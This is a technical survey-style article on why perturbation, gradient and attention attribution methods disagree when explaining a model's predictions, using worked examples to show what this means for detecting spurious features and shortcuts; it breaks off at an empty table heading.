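# Why perturbation, gradient and attention explanations of the same prediction disagree, and what that means for finding spurious biases

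## What attribution methods compute and how their faithfulness is scored

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each raw feature of the input, such as each word of a sentence, pixel of a photograph, or column of a loan application. The list of scores is called an attribution. A high score should mean that the feature mattered to the prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these techniques over the past decade or so, and engineers use them to check what a model has learned before they rely on it. But two techniques applied to the same prediction often give very different scores.

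*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common attribution methods on one film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". The model was BERT, a language model trained here to label review sentences as positive or negative. One gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with a label could not have told from these scores whether the sentence supported that suspicion. The model and sentence were the same each time, so the difference has to come from what the methods calculate.

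Let $x$ be the input, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ its features, and $s(x)$ the model's score for the class it predicted. The score is usually a probability, or else a logit, the unbounded number from which the model computes the probability. The class stays fixed when the input changes.

### Perturbation methods

Occlusion is the simplest method. It removes one feature and records how far the score falls:

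$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to image classifiers by covering portions of the picture. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did it to text by erasing words. Their version follows the score of the correct label, which need not be the predicted one, so a negative value picks out a word that misleads the model. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" improved the prediction of the network they studied, and the word scored −0.90.

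Occlusion requires only query access to the model and takes $n+1$ queries for $n$ features. Its weakness is that it removes features one at a time. If either of two words is enough to produce the prediction, removing one of them changes little, so both score near zero.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by making thousands of copies of the input, each with a random set of words missing, and query the model on every copy. They then fit a linear model to the answers, counting the copies that resemble the original more heavily:

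$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(s(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is a copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words it still has, $D$ measures its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast its weight falls with that distance. A word's attribution is its coefficient $w_i$, roughly the average difference its presence makes among the copies with the most weight. A cap on the number of words keeps the list readable. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear fit where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and that the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

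SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected score when it knows only the features in the set $S$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

which is the change that feature $i$ makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. Two words are enough to see how this departs from occlusion. Suppose a model gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, "not" alone 0.6, "good" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. Occlusion gives "good" a score of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. SHAP averages that +0.3 with the −0.4 that "good" contributes when it arrives first, and gets −0.05. The two methods differ on whether "good" counted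 for or against the prediction, and neither has made a mistake.

SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value $v(\varnothing)$; in the example, −0.05 for "good" and +0.45 for "not" make 0.40. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the name "additive feature attributions" for scores with this property. LIME does not guarantee it. Lundberg and Lee proved, however, that LIME's regression reproduces Shapley values exactly if one drops the penalty on complexity and changes the weights, so that a copy with $k$ of the $n$ features present counts in proportion to

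$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies of a sentence that are missing almost none or almost all of its words, whereas LIME gives copies steadily less weight the further they are from the original. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from this choice of weights.

All of these methods need a baseline, a stand-in for the absent feature. One can delete a word or replace it with a mask token, grey out an image patch, or fill an empty table column with values from other rows. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, write that it is unclear how to choose a baseline. The choice matters even in a small table. To hide a loan applicant's income, one can draw incomes from everybody in the data or only from people who match the applicant in the remaining columns.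 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two procedures agree only if the columns are statistically independent. Income and rent, for example, are not independent.

### Gradient methods

A gradient method takes derivatives without removing words or pixels. This requires access to the model's internals and a differentiable model, which excludes random forests.

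The plain gradient of a feature is $\partial s/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, where each pixel's brightness shows the size of its derivative. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so each word has several hundred derivatives that must be combined into one number. A common choice is the L2 norm, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i}s\rVert_2$, which is the length of the vector of derivatives.

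Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, $\nabla_{x_i}s \cdot x_i$. It is motivated by linear models, where coefficient times value is exactly what a feature adds to the output. Unlike the gradient's norm, the result can be negative. For example, a word with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (−3, 1) has a gradient norm of about 3.2, perhaps the largest in the sentence, but its gradient times input is −7, perhaps the lowest. This difference in sign alone could put "eastwood" at the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

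Both methods look at the model only at the input itself, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line function on which that fails. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the only feature a score of zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

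$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in $s$. In general, the attributions sum to $s(x) - s(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

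Integrated gradients also requires a baseline $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a zero embedding for text; others have used the average embedding or the embedding of the mask token. The choice matters because each input's score is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however the model uses it, so the map would not show that a model had learned to look for a black label in the corner of a photograph.

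### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine the vectors at different word positions into a weighted sum, $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. An attention explanation uses these weights as importance scores for the positions. This requires no extra computation because the model already calculates the weights, but it does require access to the model's internals.

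A weight of 0.4 means that the vector at that position makes up 40% of the mixture. Whether this raised or lowered the score depends on what later layers do with the mixture. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) also note in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, that attention usually operates on vectors $h_i$ that earlier layers have already mixed with their neighbours. The vector at "film" may therefore contain much information from the preceding word "dreadful", so a large weight on "film" is weak evidence that the word "film" mattered.

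### Faithfulness, plausibility and two scores

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

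They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that better user decisions don't show that explanations are faithful, and imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, yet every highlight would be false. They would rather grade faithfulness by degree than call explanations simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies the model and someone will always find an input on which it fails.

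Measuring a degree takes a test, and DeYoung and colleagues supplied the two that researchers now use most widely on text. Let $R$ be the set of top-scored words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without those words and $x_R$ is those words alone. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative, and an explanation puts "dreadful" and "boring" at the top. Without the two words the probability falls to 0.35; with nothing else it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.55, and high is good, because the prediction needed the words. Sufficiency is 0.10, and low is good, because the words nearly carry the prediction by themselves. Either number can be negative, which for comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident once its supposed reasons had gone.

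The experimenter must also choose how many words to include in $R$. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, which made the test depend slightly on the human judgement it was meant to exclude. For their main comparison, they averaged scores over cut-offs from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed better with the annotators, scoring 0.417 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.280 for LIME. If comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, attention was more plausible but less faithful than LIME on this dataset.

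That proviso is still disputed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and calls their validation an open problem.

### Disagreement between attributions, between tests and between settings

The literature often uses "disagreement" for several things at once. In the "eastwood" case, it means that attributions of one prediction differ from each other, which is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which attribution is correct is usually badly posed, since each method defines importance through its own choice of baseline, path or neighbourhood.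 This seems right about the attribution scores, but it helps the developer less. The developer asked whether the model relies on the name "eastwood", and the answer does not depend on anyone's choice of baseline.

Faithfulness scores can also rank the same attributions differently. In the film-review results of DeYoung and colleagues, the plain gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). Those margins are small enough to be noise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows the same conflict without measurement error, using a constructed model of four on-off features that outputs 1 when all four are on. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives an output of 0.35, and removing those two gives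 0.25. For features 3 and 4, the outputs are 0.30 and 0.05. An explanation that names 2 and 3 therefore has the better sufficiency (0.65 against 0.70), while one that names 3 and 4 has the better comprehensiveness (0.95 against 0.75). A list of top features can mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and Shanklin and colleagues argue that only the explanation's use can settle which claim to test.

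Versions of a single method can also disagree. For BERT alone, Bastings and colleagues tried six versions of the plain gradient, two of gradient times input, eight of integrated gradients and nine of LIME. Averaging a word's derivatives instead of taking their norm turned one of the best methods in their tests into one of the worst. A report that integrated gradients failed on some model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version used.

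### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part carries during training, but adds none in deployment. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world.

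Test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's list of important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between them by test accuracy would have favored the version that generalized worse.

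In a second experiment they deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This is good evidence that people can use such an explanation when it highlights the cue the classifier relies on. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people discover cues they don't already suspect, since snow is easy to recognise and nearly half the students had thought of it unaided. The students also did not see a gradient map of the same photographs.

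*UNMASK* (2026) tests more directly whether a model uses a cue. It collects the examples in which the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. Somebody has to name the cue before running this test, and developers hope to use attributions to find it. For that purpose faithfulness matters more than plausibility, and the two may well conflict, because a faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut looks wrong. If the explanation of the newsgroup classifier had highlighted "God" and "church", it would have been easier to believe, but nobody would have known to remove "Posting" from the training data.

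## Small models that can be worked out by hand

BERT has over a hundred million parameters, so nobody can tell by reading them which of the four scores for "eastwood" came closest to what the model did. The attribution methods also disagree about a model with two inputs and a one-line formula, even though we can work out by hand exactly what that model does.

### Either feature is enough

Let a model have two features between 0 and 1 and the output

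$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the change to explain is the output's rise from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function, drawn as a simple neural network, to show that gradients and occlusion can both overlook features that a model uses.

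At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A slight change to either feature leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are zero, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion also gives two zeros, since setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and likewise for $x_2$. Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope over the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from the baseline to the input. The sum there is $2\alpha$, so each slope is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 beyond it, and each feature scores 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because the feature added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each feature comes first in half of the orders.

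LIME can give any value between these answers, depending on how it weights the inputs. Suppose it gives the original a weight of 1, each copy with one feature missing a weight of 0.5, and the empty copy a weight of 0.1. The best-fitting linear formula then has a coefficient of 0.2 for each feature. Weighting all four inputs equally would give coefficients of 0.5. The coefficients approach zero as the weight of the empty copy approaches zero.

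The gradient is zero because of saturation, meaning that the function has levelled off at the input. Occlusion gives zero because of redundancy, meaning that when either feature is removed, the other keeps the output unchanged. Saturation alone does not make occlusion give zero. In the one-feature example of Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient is also zero, but removing the feature lowers the output by 1, the full amount the feature had added.

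The faithfulness scores of the explanation that names only $x_1$ disagree in the same way. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, so the sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Removing only $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, so the comprehensiveness is 0, the worst value this model allows. Both scores are correct because $x_1$ is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

Now let $x_1$ be the object in a photograph and $x_2$ a watermark in the corner. A developer who suspects the watermark removes it, sees no change in the output, and concludes that the model doesn't rely on it. But $f(0, 1) = 1$, so if the object were missing, the model would give its full output for the watermark alone. One warning sign is that the object also scores zero. The two scores add up to 0 although the output rose by 1 from the baseline, so they must be missing an effect. Occlusion scores don't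 show this shortfall, and the developer has to query the model on the baseline to find it. Removing features in pairs would reveal the redundancy here, but would take 190 queries for a 20-word sentence and about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a photograph 224 pixels square. It would still miss redundancy among three features that can each stand in for the others.

### Both features are needed

If the formula is $f = x_1 x_2$ instead, the output is nonzero only when the object and the watermark are both present. The input and the baseline stay the same.

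| | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sufficiency of naming $x_1$ alone | 0 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| Comprehensiveness of naming $x_1$ alone | 0 (worst) | 1 (best) |
| Output for the watermark alone | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values would have revealed the first model's use of the watermark, which occlusion missed. But they give both models the same scores, even though the models behave very differently on a photograph with a watermark and no object (last row). A score of 0.5 shows that the watermark contributed to the prediction, but not whether it could produce the prediction alone.

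Changing the baseline separates the two models, but not in a helpful way. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for the product from the baseline (1, 0), which here represents the same photograph without its watermark. The object gets 0 and the watermark gets 1. In the first model, both get 0 from that baseline, because the output is already 1 without the watermark. So the baseline that seems most natural for testing a watermark gives it no attribution in the model that would respond to it even without the object, and full attribution in the model that needs both.

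Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree as they do in the table. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$, another function that needs both features. At (3, 2), with a zero baseline, every point on the straight path has the form $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. Since $x_2$ is always the smaller, only it affects the output, and integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, and occlusion gives 2 and 2. If the stronger feature is the watermark, integrated gradients scores it zero even though removing it would reduce the output to zero. The basic rule of DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues propose, has the same problem with this function, and they added a second rule to bring its scores nearer to Shapley values.

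All of this assumes that someone knows the formula. Suppose that half the training photographs show the object with a watermark and the other half show neither. Then $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, $x_1 x_2$, $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone give identical outputs on every training photograph, and training could produce any of the four. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features vary together like this, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equivalent models, and complete. Lean, a proof checker, has verified this result.

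SHAP has the same difficulty when it fills in a hidden feature from matching training photographs. The average output over the training photographs is 0.5, and knowing either feature raises the expected output to 1, so each feature gets 0.25. These values are the same for all four formulas, including $f = x_1$, which ignores the watermark. Filling in the hidden feature from all the photographs correctly gives the watermark zero under $f = x_1$, but it requires running the model on objects without watermarks, which it never saw in training.

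### One attention layer

Let one attention layer read two tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The vectors that the layer mixes, known as values, are single numbers here: 0.1 for token 1 and 2.0 for token 2. The output is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.48.$$

Token 1 ranks first by attention, with four times the weight of token 2. Multiplying each weight by its value splits the output into contributions of 0.08 from token 1 and 0.40 from token 2, so token 2 ranks first by contribution, with five times as much as token 1.

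Occlusion gives a third answer. Attention weights have to sum to one, so when token 1 leaves the text, the weight of token 2 rises from 0.2 to 1 and the output becomes 2.0. The score of token 1 is 0.48 − 2.0 = −1.52. Without token 2 the output is 0.1, so token 2 scores 0.48 − 0.1 = +0.38. In general, with $s$ for the output, $\alpha_i$ for a token's weight and $v_i$ for its value, occlusion gives

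$$a_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(v_i - s).$$

The sign of a token's effect depends only on whether its value is above or below the output, while its attention weight affects only the size. Token 1 has a low value and the largest weight, and it lowers the output more than any other token.

Token 1 scores +0.08 or −1.52 depending on the baseline. Setting its value to zero while keeping its weight at 0.8 lowers the output by 0.08, because that weight now contributes nothing. Deleting the token shifts its weight to token 2, which raises the output by 1.52. Both are common ways to remove a word, but here they give its effect opposite signs. If an empty text has an output of 0, the Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the tokens can be added, are −0.71 for token 1 and +1.19 for token 2.

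Suppose token 2 is a name that appeared by chance in positive training reviews, and the model calls a review positive when its output is above 0.3. Removing the name lowers the output to 0.1 and changes the prediction to negative, so the prediction depends on a spurious feature. A developer reading the attention weights would find four fifths of the attention on the other token and might never look at the name. Experiments are needed to find out how often attention and removal disagree like this in trained models, and researchers have argued over those experiments since 2019.

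### Each method fits a different set of inputs

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a common account of most of these numbers. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same job: they approximate the model $f$ near the input $x_0$ by a linear function $g$, choosing

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $Z$ is the distribution it comes from, which amounts to a choice of neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after the change. The perturbation methods mostly match outputs. The gradient methods match slopes. Six of the methods, with their scores for each feature of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, show how much the neighbourhood decides:

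| Method | Inputs it fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Points very close to the input, in any direction | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients at noisy copies | Points scattered around the input (here with standard deviation 0.5) | about 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | The line from zero to the input | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Copies that differ in one feature | 0 |
| LIME | On–off copies, mostly close ones | 0.2 with the weights above |
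| Kernel SHAP | On–off copies, weighted by the Shapley formula | 0.5 |

Each explanation is accurate over the region where its method fitted it. Very close to (1, 1), the function is flat, so its slope is zero. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the function rises by 1, and two coefficients of 0.5 account for the whole rise.

Han and colleagues add what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model over one neighbourhood, its worst error over some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the best linear function for the whole input space. Here the closest linear function is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is off by 0.25 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so every linear explanation of this model is off by at least 0.25 somewhere. If a model is itself linear, the distance is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error.

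The methods can disagree even on a linear model, however. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficients, 3 and 1. With a zero baseline, LIME, kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input return each coefficient times its input value, 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should recover its coefficients, so they recommend the first group for continuous data. One more unit of $x_1$ would add more to the output than one more unit of $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributed more to this output. The recommendation seems hasty because a refused borrower might reasonably want to know either.

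Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, also favour the gradient for smooth models on continuous data, based on their definition of faithfulness. They call a method locally faithful in direction if a positive score guarantees that a small increase in the feature raises the output, and a negative score guarantees that it lowers it. Under that definition, the two scores of 0.5 for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ are wrong because the function is flat at (1, 1), while scores of zero are acceptable. Sundararajan and colleagues would accept the 0.5s and reject the zeros because they require scores to add up to the total change, so no method can satisfy both requirements at this input.

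Potyka and colleagues also give a reason to distrust a local approximation that fits well. In their example, a credit model has learned to give everyone from one ethnic group a low score, and most people in the group have low incomes. An approximation that uses income and ignores ethnicity may predict the model's outputs well and so make a biased model look unbiased. Sampling only realistic applicants makes this worse, because fewer of the samples separate income from ethnicity.

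Explanations can also make a legitimate feature look spurious, even where every method agrees. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose an object's brightness $x_1$ is its own shade plus the lighting, the background's brightness $x_2$ is the lighting alone, and the target depends only on the shade. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$. With a shade of 2 and lighting of 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, the gradient for the background is −1, and its coefficient times its value is −3. Both explanations are faithful, since the model does use the background. But someone looking for spurious features would see a heavily weighted background and suspect a shortcut, when the model is using the background to correct for the lighting.

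Tests of faithfulness depend on the same choice of neighbourhood. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 measurements per country. They then changed the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved, with less movement counting as better. LIME, kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when those features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added instead. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured by deleting words, so they favour methods that fit the model's response to deletions. This may partly explain why LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness for film reviews.

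### What a score can establish about a model

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers what a user can infer from a score. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baselines. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires that the baselines reach outside the region around the input that the user wants to know about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough that behaviour inside the region does not determine behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

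Suppose the user wants to decide, from the scores alone, whether the model has some behaviour within the region, such as the output rising when a feature is raised. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. By the theorem, the sum of the two is at most 1 in the worst case over the possible models, which is no better than tossing a coin.

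Two models with a single feature can give it the same attribution score but respond in opposite directions when it increases. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = \min(3x,\, 2 - x)$ are both 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature to 1.5 increases $f$ to 1.5 and decreases $h$ to 0.5. The score depends only on the function's values at 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine the value at 1.5.

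Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to spurious features. Let $x$ be the opacity of a watermark, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully opaque), with $x = 1$ in the photograph being explained. A model that ignores the watermark and a model that outputs $4x(1 - x)$ both give 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so a complete method gives the watermark a score of zero in both. But the second model outputs 1 when the watermark is half-transparent.

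The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still do well on the models that training produces. It does not apply to linear models, where behaviour at two points determines everything in between. For very small changes the plain gradient is enough, and in the example it is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $h$. A user can also query the model directly on the changes of interest instead of inferring its behaviour from the scores. In the example, one query at 1.5 distinguishes $f$ from $h$. The one-feature counterexamples also require the feature to take values other than the baseline and the input. A word that is either present or absent has no such values, but interactions between words can cause similar problems, as the identical scores for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and $x_1 x_2$ showed.

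In the example of $f$ and $h$, integrated gradients and SHAP agree perfectly and are equally uninformative. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but that is a different claim from the theorem's.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It counts an explanation as informative if it gives the user information about the function that the prediction alone did not. Common explanations fail this test under weak or no assumptions about the model, but pass it if the model is assumed to be simple or robust. For instance, if the user already knew that the output never falls as $x$ rises, they could rule out $h$, and a positive score would indicate the direction of the effect.

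### A full-size network with weights set by hand

The correct answer can also be known for models much larger than two-feature formulas, which a sceptic could consider too small to matter. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set all 675,033 parameters of a 17-layer network by hand. They first showed why a trained network would be unsuitable. A network trained on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge reached 100% accuracy while using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attributions against both sets of objects would have penalised an attribution that correctly highlighted only those at the edge.

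Zhang and colleagues' main network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. Its first part detects exact colours, using three small circuits per target colour to check a pixel's red, green and blue values and another unit that outputs 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. Pixels of the predicted colour count for the prediction, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it. Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution map with this known answer using the F1 score, which combines the share of the highlighting that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the map highlights. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

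Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, which was (20, 20, 20) on a scale of 0 to 255 and which most people would take for black. LIME scores whole segments of an image, and its results depended on the segmentation program. It failed with one program, passed with a second, and passed with a third even at a higher pass mark of 0.6. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong, giving positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

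Zhang and colleagues also tested three common faithfulness scores, which alter pixels and measure how the output changes. They used each score to rank the attribution methods on the well-behaved network and on a version that behaves erratically on colours outside its design, as a trained network might on unfamiliar inputs. The rankings' correlations with the true ranking were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 on the well-behaved network, and fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 on the erratic one. Their networks process only images and contain no attention layers, and they accept that a hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. A failure on such a network is still hard to excuse, because its designers knew exactly which pixels mattered.

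### When a disagreement carries information

Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a definition of absence, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. For example, the two answers for token 1, +0.08 and −1.52, came from different definitions of "absent".

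They also propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Estimate the error in each method by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that explains it.

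Attention weights fail at the first step because they do not divide up an output. The third step matters for SHAP and LIME because they usually work from a sample of the possible copies, so their results can differ from one run to the next.

The first example shows that the rule is too strict in one respect. Occlusion and Shapley values use the same output, features, zero baseline and meaning of absence, and neither involves sampling error. They differ in which copies they examine. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley calculation restricted to the case in which the feature arrives last. If a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, the order of arrival makes no difference and the two methods agree exactly. When they disagree, as with 0 and 0.5 in the example, the model must contain interactions between features.

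With two features, the sign of the gap between occlusion and the Shapley value also shows how the features interact. Occlusion gives less than the Shapley value in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either feature is enough on its own, and more in $x_1 x_2$, where both are needed. If a watermark has a sizeable Shapley value but an occlusion score of zero, a developer should therefore suspect that the model can use it in place of the object, and test this by querying the model on an image that has the watermark and no object.

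## Attention weights against gradients and deletion, 2019 to 2022

In the two-token attention layer, deleting the token with four fifths of the weight raised the output. In 2019 researchers began to measure how often attention weights mislead in trained models. A dispute followed, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

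In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) began the comparison of attention weights with gradients and deletion. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word, each of which can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer mixes these vectors, and a final layer turns the mixture into a prediction. They trained such models on ten datasets, seven of them for classifying texts such as film reviews, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge summaries. The others were for answering questions and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

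"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

### Correlation with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, the size of the gradient, and how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. A τ of 0.37 means the lists agree on about 68% of pairs. The table gives the average correlation with attention, as a range where it differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that encodes each word separately, without using the words around it.

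| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Deletion, LSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
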